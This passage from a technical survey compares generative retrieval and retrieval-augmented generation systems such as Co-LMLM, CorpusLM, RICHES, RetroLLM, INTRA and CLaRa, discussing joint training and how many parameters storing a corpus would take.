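The first term is the usual loss for writing docids. For the second, the model continues an ordinary prompt, and training penalises the difference between its next-word probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the original model. On MS MARCO, perplexity ended at 88 instead of 54,000, while Recall@10 fell only from 63.9% to 63.5%. On Natural Questions, Recall@10 fell from 74.0% to 65.8%, though a version that adjusts the penalty during training reached 72.9%. The protection is partial, since SpeakGR's most likely next word still differed from the original model's about half the time.

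Neither term rewards the model for knowing what the documents contain. The first rewards generating docids, and the second keeps the model close to a copy that was not trained on the collection. SpeakGR therefore helps preserve the language skills needed to read a fetched document, though Fu and colleagues did not test question answering. Even training directly on the documents' text may not be enough, since *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) points out that this doesn't directly teach a model to answer questions.

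### Identifiers that are also answers

Some identifiers contain the answer. A system that generates page titles can respond to "Who wrote Hamlet?" with "William Shakespeare". Tay and colleagues distinguish DSI from such systems because it aims to find a document that contains the answer, not one whose title is the answer.

A page title can answer a question only when the answer has its own page. The title "William Shakespeare" answers "Who wrote Hamlet?", but it is also the right output for "When was the author of Hamlet born?", which it doesn't answer. A system that presented titles as answers would therefore also have to work out which kind of question it had received.

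SEAL can also write the answer as one of its phrases. Takacs and colleagues concluded that it answers from memory first. If so, a wrong guess can bring up the wrong evidence. When asked which country bordering China is mostly desert, SEAL returned Pakistan, Russia and North Korea instead of Mongolia.

SEAL's phrases, however, come from both the model's weights and the FM-index, which determines which tokens may come next. If "played the villain" is always followed by "Sauron" in the collection, the index allows nothing else after those words, even if the model gives "Sauron" a tiny probability. In that case, the text store supplies the answer during decoding.

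Text identifiers can also contain more than a name. A summary used as a docid contains some of the document's content, which the model has to learn to write. If the docid were the whole document, the model would have to recite the document from memory. At the other extreme, numbers and codes contain no readable content.

### What the model knew beforehand

A language model also stores many facts from pretraining, so it can answer some questions without a lookup. *PAIRS* (2025) describes a system that retrieves text only for some questions. On the questions it answered without retrieval, its answers exactly matched the correct one 50.5% of the time, averaged over six datasets. Forcing it to retrieve text for the same questions raised this only to 53.5%.

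Retrieved text can also make answers worse. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested language models on scientific questions that require several facts. With retrieval, the models gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory.

Retrieval itself can draw on knowledge a language model gained in pretraining. *Generative Retrieval with Few-shot Indexing* (2024) proposes relying mainly on this knowledge to assign and generate docids, partly because heavy training on docids may cause the model to lose it.

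All this knowledge comes from pretraining, not from learning docids. It doesn't help with a company's internal documents or with anything written after pretraining. It also makes experiments on Wikipedia hard to interpret, because the model probably read the articles during pretraining.

Learning document identifiers teaches a model which document to fetch, but nobody has shown that it also teaches the model to state what the document contains. Any information not already in the model's weights must come from the text store, unless further training adds it.

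### What the separation costs

Keeping retrieval and answering separate has practical advantages. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) notes that putting all the text into one long prompt takes a lot of computation, and that even models that accept long prompts become unreliable when the relevant facts are few and scattered. But the separation also has disadvantages.

Retrievers learn to find relevant documents, which may not be the most useful ones for answering a question. A long article about the Lord of the Rings films is relevant to the question of who played Sauron, but a single sentence from another document may help the answering model more. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) reports a controlled test on 2,724 Google questions. The test kept the language model, the prompt and the five candidate passages from BM25 fixed, and changed only the selection and order of the passages. A better relevance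 score did not reliably lead to better answers, and the mismatch was larger when the model could receive five passages instead of one.

*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a similar problem with a trainable memory attached to a language model. A memory trained to imitate a retriever can predict accurately on its own and still fail to improve the model's output. A memory trained on how retrieved text changed the model's predictions spoiled 21% fewer of the model's correct answers than one trained by imitation.

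Another cost is that a wrong answer doesn't correct the retriever. A standard generative retriever trains on queries paired with relevant documents, and its weights stay the same however badly the answering model does afterwards. The formula of Lewis and colleagues, which adds up the answer's probability over the retrieved passages, shows what such a correction would look like. If the passages' probabilities come from scores $s_z$ through a softmax, then

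$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial s_z} = p(z \mid x, y) - p(z \mid x)$$

where $p(z \mid x, y)$ is the share of the answer's total probability that comes from passage z.

Suppose the retriever gives two passages probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the answering model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 with the first passage and 0.8 with the second. The passages contribute 0.06 and 0.32 to the correct answer's total probability, so the second accounts for 84% of it. Its slope is 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44, and the first passage's is −0.44. Training would raise the second passage's score even if a person had labelled the first one as relevant. A generative retriever also gives each docid a probability, so the same calculation is possible, but standard training doesn't include it.

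Separation also makes it harder to combine facts from several documents. Suppose someone asks where the actor who played Sauron was born, and his birthplace is in a separate biography. Sala Baker's name isn't in the question, so the retriever has to choose the biography before anyone has read document 41 and learned his name. Adding another round of retrieval after reading the first document can solve this.

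### The case for keeping facts outside

An external store also has advantages. People can correct a fact by editing the text, and they can check an answer against its source. The model can also be smaller if it has fewer facts to memorise. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, pursue these advantages deliberately, by training a language model to look facts up instead of learning them:

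1. A large language model marks the facts in 60,000 documents and writes a question for each fact. Two smaller models learn from these examples and mark up the rest of the training text.
2. Co-LMLM learns to predict the next token, but the tokens of the marked facts don't count. If M is the set of their positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

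3. A second loss teaches the model to produce, at the start of each fact, a vector close to the one it produces for the matching question.
4. The store keeps each fact as a short piece of text, along with its vector and a link to the source document.
5. When the model is writing and needs a fact, it produces a special marker. The system finds the stored fact whose vector is closest to the model's hidden state at that point and inserts it into the text. The model then continues writing.

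For example, when the model is asked who wrote the novel "Smoke", it produces the marker, receives "Lisa Unger" and completes the sentence. The lookup returns the fact itself, so nobody has to search a document for it.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia and other web text. PopQA here consists of questions about little-known people and things, and SimpleQA is deliberately difficult. The extra passages in the last two rows are four Wikipedia passages found with BM25.

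| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Standard model with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 |
| Co-LMLM with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 |

On a test of completing factual statements, Co-LMLM got 33.3% right without its store, compared with 50.5% for the standard model. Many of the facts are therefore outside its weights, though some remain inside. Moving facts out did not harm general language understanding, where the two models averaged 55.1% and 55.0% on five tests.

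The standard model with passages from ordinary retrieval did better than Co-LMLM alone on TriviaQA but worse on the other two tests. The results support looking facts up more clearly than they support Co-LMLM's way of doing it.

The claim about model size is also only partly true. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on far more text, scored 24.0% on PopQA, less than half of Co-LMLM's score, but beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA with 45.1%. Co-LMLM's small parameter count also excludes its store of about 240 million facts.

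Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Co-LMLM on it, added the facts to the store and then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. On questions about the deleted material, the model was statistically indistinguishable from one that had never trained on it, and its other abilities did not suffer. A method that removes knowledge by changing an ordinary model's weights made that model less useful. Deletion is easy in Co-LMLM because each fact is in one place, whereas a generative retriever's associations with a docid are spread through its weights.

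Most of the remaining errors come from retrieval. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. In 32 of these cases, it searched for the right kind of fact but retrieved nothing containing the expected answer, and in 12 it did not search for the necessary fact. In the remaining case, it retrieved the right fact but failed to use it. Some questions were ambiguous. For example, at least five books are titled "Rage", and when asked for the author, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward, while the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

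### How much to learn and how much to look up

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between learning text and looking it up. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then tested the models on nine benchmarks, letting them retrieve five passages per question from stores of different sizes. Some stores contained new text from the same source, and others contained text the model had already trained on.

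The main measure was how well a model predicted the correct answer, expressed as perplexity. For a model with n billion parameters, t training tokens per parameter and r billion tokens in its store, Singh and colleagues describe the improvement from retrieval as

$$\frac{C \log(1 + \eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,(t/10)^{\zeta}}$$

with the constants fitted separately for each benchmark. A positive δ means that smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means that models with less training per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.60, so with everything else in the formula equal, a model with 30 million parameters gains about 16 times as much as one with 3 billion.

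Accuracy showed the opposite pattern, with larger and more thoroughly trained models gaining more on all six multiple-choice benchmarks for which Singh and colleagues could fit the formula to accuracy. The two findings are compatible. If a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 3%, perplexity improves a lot, but the model still answers wrongly if it gives another option 10%.

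The comparison between new and familiar text is the most direct evidence on whether answering needs the text itself. Stores of familiar text gave models with at least 728 million parameters 72% to 92% of the improvement that new text gave. These models had already trained on the familiar text, which teaches a model more than docids do, yet they still benefited from seeing it again. Evidently, a model that has trained on a text can't always use it when answering a question. However, the largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and the benefit may be smaller for today's much larger models.

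A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement observed, and making the store up to 20 times larger added little. This probably depends on the benchmarks, which largely test general knowledge that many web pages can supply. Answering a question about a particular contract requires having that contract in the store, however large the store is.

Singh and colleagues also estimated when it is better to put text in the store than to train on it. Above roughly five training tokens per parameter (about 5 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters), adding one more token to the store improved perplexity more than training on one more token. This is partly because further training helps less and less, so the store's advantage can be large in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

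This comparison is based on tokens and leaves out computation. For the smallest model, turning its largest store of 600 million tokens into vectors took about 12 times as much computation as training the model. For the largest model, turning a store of 20 billion tokens into vectors took about a quarter as much computation as training. Every question also takes more computation to answer, since five retrieved passages can fill the model's entire 4,096-token input.

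## One model that retrieves and answers while the text stays outside

One model can both retrieve documents and answer from them while their text stays in an external store. Researchers have combined the two tasks by training the same weights for both, by having a model write the evidence and the answer in one decoding pass, and by ranking documents with the same vectors that the model reads when it answers. Sharing a model does not automatically remove the drawbacks of separating the tasks. For instance, training on a wrong answer can correct the retrieval only if it passes the answer's error back to whatever chose the documents.

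### The same weights for two tasks

*UniGen* (Li, Zhou and Dou, 2023) gives a small T5 one encoder and two decoders, one to write a docid and one to write an answer. GPT-3.5 summarizes each document, and the summary serves as the docid, so both decoders write ordinary language. GPT-3.5 also writes a short background text for each question from its own knowledge, and UniGen reads this text as its input.

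Training starts with ten synthetic queries per passage, each with an answer from another language model. UniGen reads a query together with the passage and learns to write both the docid and the answer. It then trains on human questions. The loss combines the errors of the two decoders:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{docid}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

On about 100,000 Wikipedia passages, UniGen put the right passage first for 63.7% of the Google questions, compared with 63.5% for the best separate retriever. Its answers exactly matched the correct one for 44.1% of the questions, well above the 30.2% of a closed-book T5 but below the 55.8% of a generative retriever with a separate answering model. The shortfall is unsurprising, since UniGen's answer decoder never reads the retrieved passages. In a second version, a separate model, GPT-3.5, reads the passages and the first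 answer and rewrites the background text. Two such rounds raised exact match to 57.8%.

Sharing the encoder made little difference. On MS MARCO, using two encoders instead of one lowered Recall@1 from 38.8% to 37.9% and the answer score (BLEU-1, which counts words in common with a reference answer) from 17.0 to 16.5. Leaving out GPT-3.5's background texts lowered the answer score to 12.3. The answer's error reaches the shared encoder, but it doesn't depend on which docid the other decoder writes, so UniGen can't learn from it which documents help with answering.

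Li, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *CorpusLM*, used a single model for everything. One version starts from T5 with 220 million parameters and another from Llama 2 with 7 billion. The training mixes several tasks:

- Retrieval: the model reads a question and writes a ranked list of docids. Most questions have only one or a few labelled documents, so BM25 and a dense model supply the rest of the list.
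- Closed-book answering: the model answers from the question alone.
- Open-book answering: the model writes docids, the system inserts the passages they name, and the model copies out the useful sentences and then writes the answer.
- Docid exercises: the model writes docids for a synthetic query, for a summary or for a related docid, and writes a summary when given only a docid.

The last exercise is unusual because it asks the model for a document's content. Tay and colleagues had found that a DSI model trained on its documents only to produce content from docids could not retrieve at all, but CorpusLM uses this exercise alongside many others. Removing all the docid exercises lowered the T5 version's retrieval score on the Google questions by about two points. Because they were removed together, this doesn't show how much the summaries contributed.

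The table gives results on three datasets from the KILT benchmark, including HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two documents. Retrieval scores are R-precision for passages, and answer scores are exact match.

| System | Google questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval** | | | |
| E5, dense | 39.4 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 2 trained only to retrieve | 40.6 | 40.4 | 48.4 |
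| CorpusLM, Llama 2 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 50.6 |
| **Answers** | | | |
| CorpusLM, Llama 2, closed-book | 29.6 | 26.1 | 41.3 |
| Separate dense retriever and answering model | 50.1 | 36.5 | 69.6 |
| CorpusLM, T5, open-book | 53.4 | 41.0 | 70.9 |
| CorpusLM, Llama 2, open-book | 55.4 | 42.2 | 72.4 |

CorpusLM outperforms the separate systems even in its T5 version, which has half as many parameters as the pair it is compared with. But that pair uses an older dense retriever, and CorpusLM also has the ranked lists, the copied sentences and the docid exercises. The ablations remove these parts one at a time and don't isolate the benefit of training the two tasks together.

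In the closed-book row, the model answers only 29.6% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 55.4% when it has the passages it retrieves. It uses the same weights in both cases, so the gain comes from the text of the passages. Training on a wrong answer changes weights that retrieval also uses, but it gives no direct feedback on the choice of passages, because the labels, BM25 and the dense model fixed the target docids beforehand.

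Li and colleagues report that the T5 version takes 426 megabytes of storage and the separate pair takes 51.2 gigabytes. Neither figure seems to include any text, since the first is about the size of 220 million weights at two bytes each and the second about that of one 768-number vector for each of KILT's 16.6 million passages.

### Evidence and answer in one pass

CorpusLM has to stop writing while the system inserts passages. *From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024) avoids this by having the model write the evidence itself. RICHES alternates between free text and sentences that must exist in the collection. For those sentences, it uses an FM-index, as SEAL does, to block any token that would produce text not found in the collection. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 without further training, giving it an instruction and three worked examples.

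One of their test questions asks which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell" later held. RICHES writes the following (the notes are slightly reworded):

| Kind of text | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Free note | Actress who played Corliss Archer |
| Sentence from the collection | Shirley Temple starred as Corliss Archer in Kiss and Tell |
| Free note | Government position of Shirley Temple |
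| Sentence from the collection | Shirley Temple Black served as Chief of Protocol of the United States |
| Free answer | Chief of Protocol of the United States |

The question doesn't mention Shirley Temple, so it poses the same difficulty as asking where the actor who played Sauron was born. But in RICHES, the model has already generated her name when the second search begins.

Let K be the set of allowed sentences and Q(y) the sentences that an output y marks as evidence. The probability of the output for a question x is

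$$P(y \mid x, K) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{s \in Q(y)} \mathbb{1}_K(s) \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}_K(s)$ is 1 if the sentence s is in the collection and 0 if it isn't, so a single invented sentence rules out the whole output. Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The system uses constrained decoding instead of computing Z.

Beam search can still drop the right sentence if its beginning looks unpromising. RICHES therefore searches 256 million short statements that another model derived from Wikipedia's sentences. On the Google questions, the first result was correct 33.9% of the time with these statements and 20.6% with the original sentences. For the question of who holds the most world records, Wikipedia's sentence about Ashrita Furman mentions that he holds the most only at the end, after two other facts, whereas the short statement contains only that fact.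 RICHES keeps ten candidates while it writes evidence but only one while it writes notes, because otherwise slightly different wordings of the same note would fill the beam.

The next table gives F1 and attribution scores. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and attribution is another model's estimate of how well the evidence supports the answer. Each MuSiQue question takes two to four facts to answer. The iterative system splits a question into parts and calls a dense retriever for each part.

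| System | Google questions, F1 | Attribution | HotpotQA, F1 | Attribution | MuSiQue, F1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 41.4 | | 39.1 | | 18.3 | |
| Dense retriever, one passage | 41.9 | 48.7 | 34.9 | 19.6 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| Iterative dense retrieval | 34.4 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 17.5 | 38.4 |
| RICHES | 40.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 19.1 | 39.6 |
| RICHES, larger model | 46.7 | 59.6 | 51.1 | 35.6 | 28.2 | 37.5 |

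Jain and colleagues report that their system beats the iterative system by 15 points on HotpotQA and 11 on MuSiQue, but theirs used the larger PaLM 2 while the iterative system used the smaller one. When both systems use the smaller model, the leads are 6.8 and 1.6 points.

The evidence also does little to improve the answers. Without any retrieval, the smaller model scores 1.2 points higher than RICHES on the Google questions and at most two points lower on the other datasets. RICHES does add text that a reader can check, though on HotpotQA this text supports little more than a third of the answers. All the tests use Wikipedia, which the models had seen in pretraining, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine unfamiliar collections. They inspected 50 HotpotQA failures and found that in 52% of them, the necessary statement was in the index but the model didn't write it.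 In another 40%, the statement was missing or unclear on its own.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *RetroLLM*, trained a model for this way of working. They first measured how constrained writing goes wrong. An evidence sentence typically begins well, but within about 13 tokens the constraint has led the model into an irrelevant document. Limiting the model to relevant documents largely prevented this, so RetroLLM narrows the collection before it writes evidence:

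1. The model writes a few key phrases that occur somewhere in the collection. Documents with these phrases score higher, especially if the phrases are rare.
2. A separate word-based retriever contributes more words and its own ranking, and the system merges the two rankings.
3. The system finds the stretches of text around these words in the best documents, and a separate reranking model scores how relevant each stretch is.
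4. The model writes evidence from these documents only. Tokens that lead towards relevant stretches get a bonus.
5. Once it has enough evidence, the model writes the answer.

If l(t) is the model's own score for token t, and $S(w)$ is the relevance of a stretch w that the token could lead to, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde l(t) = l(t) + \lambda \max_{w} S(w)$$

Suppose two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5, the best stretches they lead to have relevance 0.1 and 0.9, and λ is 1. The adjusted scores are 2.1 and 2.4, so the second token now ranks higher. The bonus plays the same role as PAG's quick scores.

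On the Google questions, RetroLLM reached an F1 of 49.8 and used 302 tokens per question. An ordinary retrieval pipeline reached 41.1 with 919 tokens, and the best of the more elaborate pipelines reached 48.4 with 3,002. On HotpotQA, RetroLLM's F1 was 47.2 and the best pipeline's was 41.5. On PopQA, which was not in its training data, RetroLLM had a lower F1 than the best pipeline (43.0 compared with 47.5) but higher accuracy (65.7% compared with 59.8%).

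RetroLLM doesn't use dense vectors, but it still needs the word-based retriever and the reranker for every question. Similar tools also select the evidence it trains on. A language model then checks that some of this evidence answers the question, so correct answers influence the training data. But the evidence is fixed during training, so an error in the answer doesn't lead RetroLLM to prefer a different sentence as evidence.

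### Searching with the vectors that the model reads

INTRA, the system in *Retrieval from Within*, stores the collection as vectors that its own decoder can read. It uses T5Gemma 2, a language model with an encoder and a decoder of about 4 billion parameters each. INTRA uses the decoder's cross-attention to search a whole collection:

1. The encoder processes each chunk of about 130 tokens once, and the system stores the resulting vectors.
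2. For a new question, BM25 picks ten chunks. The decoder processes the question, 64 additional trained tokens and the vectors of these chunks.
3. At the additional tokens, the decoder produces the query vectors that it would use for cross-attention. The system compares them with every chunk in the collection, so it can find chunks that BM25 missed.
4. The decoder writes the answer from the vectors of the four best chunks and BM25's first choice.

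The score of chunk i follows ColBERT's rule:

$$s_i = \sum_a \max_b\; q_a^\top k_{i,b}$$

Here $q_a$ are the decoder's query vectors and $k_{i,b}$ are the chunk's vectors. To save computation, the system compares seven averaged vectors per chunk instead of all 130 or so.

Without the ten initial chunks, the share of HotpotQA questions for which the first five results contained all the necessary evidence fell from 70.1% to 40.7%. INTRA's own encoder can choose these chunks about as well as BM25 does, but it needs more computation.

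*Retrieval from Within* compares INTRA with other retrievers on 759,000 Wikipedia chunks, with T5Gemma 2 writing the answer in every case. The table gives F1 scores. 2WikiMultihopQA also has questions that need several facts.

| Retriever | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Google questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 16.8 | 51.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 embedding model with reranker | 53.6 | 50.8 | 22.5 | 64.2 | 47.5 |
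| INTRA | 60.6 | 56.4 | 23.3 | 63.4 | 50.9 |

INTRA's advantage comes from questions that need several facts, especially those in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. A further experiment suggests this is because INTRA is better at finding the chunk that contains the answer. Many HotpotQA questions need both this chunk and a linking chunk, which identifies the person or thing in question. Removing the answer chunk made the correct answer far less probable, while removing the linking chunk made hardly any difference. INTRA ranked the answer chunk in its top ten for 73.9% of these questions, compared with 61.9% for a multi-vector retriever. It found the linking chunk less often (84.0% compared with 91.1%), but still found both chunks more often.

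The results are weaker evidence for sharing one set of vectors. INTRA's additional tokens were trained on labelled evidence from these four datasets, whereas the other retrievers were general-purpose models. Some of those had also trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. INTRA's chunks closed 60.2% of the gap in exact match between random chunks and complete evidence when INTRA's own decoder answered, and 58.8% with the best of the other answering models tested. Using the same decoder for both tasks therefore added little.

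INTRA's vectors for 100 million tokens take up 512 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the text. Storing them means the model doesn't have to process the retrieved text again, so with 20 chunks its first word appears after 34 milliseconds instead of 103, not counting retrieval. But each further word takes slightly longer, and INTRA is a little slower overall for an answer of 128 tokens.

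INTRA's additional tokens learn retrieval from labels that mark which chunks are relevant, not from errors in the answer. The decoder is frozen at that stage.

### Letting the answer train the retrieval

*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did connect the two. A language model is first trained to compress each document into a few vectors, using questions, answers and paraphrases that another model wrote for two million Wikipedia documents. The compressor is then frozen, and a copy of it learns to turn questions into vectors of the same kind. The system selects the documents whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's, and an answering model reads those vectors instead of the text. All further training uses only the error in the answer.

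As with DGI's choice of codes, the selection step provides no gradient. DGI replaced the choice with a weighted average during training. CLaRa uses a "straight-through" estimate instead, which keeps the hard choice:

$$Z = Z_{\text{hard}} + Z_{\text{soft}} - \mathrm{sg}(Z_{\text{soft}})$$

$Z_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for the selected document and 0 for the others, and $Z_{\text{soft}}$ contains softmax weights computed from the scores. The function sg returns its input unchanged but makes it a constant during training. The last two terms cancel when the model answers, so it reads only the selected document. The gradient, however, flows only through $Z_{\text{soft}}$, as if the model had read a weighted mixture of all the candidates.

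Suppose three documents have the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the model reads the first. Let $a_i$ be the rate at which the answer's error would change if a little of document i's vectors were added to the input. With a temperature of 1, the slope of the error with respect to document i's score is

$$Z_i\,(a_i - \bar a), \qquad \bar a = \sum_j Z_j a_j$$

where $Z_i$ is the soft weight. If the rates are 0, −1 and 0.5, their weighted average is −0.2 and the slopes are 0.10, −0.24 and 0.14. Training therefore raises the second document's score and lowers the other two, although the model never read the second document. This is an approximation, because a small step towards a document's vectors may not predict what reading the whole document would do.

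The best evidence that it works comes from tests in which CLaRa ranked 20 candidate documents that always included the relevant ones. On HotpotQA, CLaRa had 96.2% of the relevant documents in its first five results, compared with 85.9% for a strong reranker trained on relevance labels. It also beat a version of itself trained on such labels. But that version started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and CLaRa itself ranked documents less well when it started from that checkpoint.

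CLaRa also learned to add information to a question. One question was how many yards the nephew of the football player Ivory Lee Brown gained as a freshman in 2004. When He and colleagues translated the question's vectors back into words, the words included "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which aren't in the question. The nephew, Adrian Peterson, played for Oklahoma, and the article about him contains the answer.

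CLaRa was less impressive at answering. With documents compressed to a sixteenth of their length, it averaged an F1 of 40.3 on four datasets, while DRO, a system that trains retrieval and answering together on ordinary text, averaged 42.0. (The paper's text reports that CLaRa beat DRO on the Google questions with 51.4, but its table lists 50.9 for CLaRa and 51.0 for DRO.) The checkpoint that was better at ranking was worse at answering, with an average F1 of 36.2.

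CLaRa doesn't search the whole collection, either. Another retriever first supplies 20 documents, and the answer's error only affects how CLaRa ranks them. The document vectors stay fixed, so the system doesn't have to encode the collection again after every update.

### Does training together help?

*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares the two strategies in ordinary pipelines, where a small dense retriever and a language model have separate weights. The retriever learned from relevance labels in independent training and from the answer's error in joint training, which used the method of Lewis and colleagues. The figures are averages over four pairs of models.

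| Training | HotpotQA, exact match | Recall@5 | Hours | PopQA, exact match | Recall@5 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Independent | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |
| Answering model first, then retriever | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |

Joint training, which uses the answer's error to train the retriever, gave recall two to three points higher than training the retriever on labels. But the answers improved by a point at most, and training took about twice as long or more. Lawton and colleagues recommend independent training where labels exist and joint training mainly where they don't. They note that the label-trained retriever might have done better with larger batches.

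These pipelines tested joint training without shared weights, while *ShiftRAG* (Ko, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested the two together. Ko, Jeong and Kim added small sets of trainable weights to the language model Gemma 2 and trained it both to produce vectors for retrieval and to write answers. The table gives their results on HotpotQA.

| Training | Added weights | Recall@2 | Exact match | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
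| Together | Shared | 49.0 | 13.0 | 21 |
| Together | Separate | 52.6 | 47.3 | 23 |
| Separately | Separate | 66.0 | 56.1 | 10 |

With shared weights, the two tasks pulled in opposing directions in 84% of updates. If $g_r$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the retrieval and answer losses, one joint update with learning rate η changes the retrieval loss by about

$$-\eta\,\left(\lVert g_r \rVert^2 + g_r^\top g_a\right)$$

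A negative product $g_r^\top g_a$ slows the improvement in retrieval, and a sufficiently negative one reverses it. For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_a$ is (−2, 1), the sum in brackets is 1 − 2 = −1, so the update makes retrieval worse.

The drop to 13.0% may overstate the harm to answering. The same model had an F1 of 34.3, so many of its answers contained correct words without exactly matching the reference answer. Some of the drop may come from the form of the answers rather than their content.

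Training one model to both retrieve and answer does not always cause interference. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained a single model, GritLM, to produce vectors and to write text, and found that it matched equivalent models trained for only one of those tasks. GritLM can also reuse computations between the two tasks, which made it more than 60% faster on long texts. In Ko and colleagues' tests, it did worse than a separate retriever paired with Gemma 2, with 44.3% exact match on HotpotQA compared with 51.4%, but the two systems used different models to write their answers. The conflict in ShiftRAG may depend on how the model was trained or on how few weights the tasks had to share. That conflict also involved retrieval with vectors, whereas UniGen and CorpusLM train retrieval as another writing task, and neither showed a comparable collapse.

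ShiftRAG trains the retriever and the answering model separately but passes more than text between them. For each retrieved document, it turns the vectors of the question and the document into five additional vectors, adjusted for how relevant the document is, and the answering model reads them along with the text. Removing these additional vectors lowered exact match from 56.1% to 52.3% on HotpotQA and from 30.5% to 24.5% on MuSiQue. Stating the relevance scores in words instead recovered only part of the loss, raising exact match to 53.3% and 26.5%. An answering model can therefore benefit from what the retriever computed even if the two are never trained together.

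## Answering from the weights and naming the source

*Rethinking Search* proposed a corpus model that would hold the content of the documents in its weights, answer from that content and cite the sources. This goes further than a shared model that reads from a text store. The weights need enough room for the content. The model has to recall a fact even when a question words it differently from the document, and it has to name a document that supports its answer. Its developers also need a way to correct or remove what it has learned.

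### How much room the text needs

Naming one of the 201 million pages that Xu and colleagues indexed takes 27.6 bits. Storing what a page says takes far more. Suppose that a page has 3,000 characters and that each character costs about one bit, so the page takes 3,000 bits. If there are N pages with b bits each and a parameter can hold c bits, the model needs

$$\text{parameters} = \frac{N \times b}{c}$$

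With c = 2, that comes to about 2.8 billion parameters for the identifiers and 300 billion for the text.

The figure of one bit per character comes from text compression. A language model can compress text because it can predict it. A token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits and a nearly certain one takes almost none. *Llamazip* (2025) reports an average of 2.07 bits per character for its own method and cites 0.84 for an earlier method, LLMZip, on a document that was probably not in the model's training data. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the number of bits per character keeps falling as the model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. These figures leave out whatever a model can predict from its general knowledge of English,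 which it needs to store only once. The full text would take about 250 billion parameters at 0.84 bits per character, or about 620 billion at 2.07.

The figure of two bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained language models from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They then used how well each model predicted the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. Well-trained models of many sizes and designs reached about two bits per parameter, but only after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, they reached one bit.

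Other experiments give different values. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that its models stored 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels, but does not present this as an upper limit. At these rates, storing the full text would take about 170 billion and 770 billion parameters respectively. Xu and colleagues' model stored 0.66 bits per parameter by their count, though it was probably not full.

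### Facts take less room than wording

A model can answer questions about a page without being able to recite it. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies show how large the difference can be. Each one gives a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a subject (100) and an employer (263), along with a working city that follows from the employer. Someone who already knows the name therefore needs

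$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

to record all the facts. The example biography in the paper is about 330 characters long, so its wording would take some 330 bits at one bit per character. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) similarly points out that text compression can save space by changing the wording while largely keeping the meaning.

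Ordinary pages are harder to measure because nobody has a list of all the facts in them. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which total 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is at most about 0.7 bits per word, or 340 bits for a 500-word page.

| What the weights hold | Bits per page | Parameters for 201 million pages |
|---|---|---|
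| One identifier | 27.6 | 2.8 billion |
| The facts, at 0.7 bits per word | 340 | 34 billion |
| The full wording | 3,000 | 300 billion |

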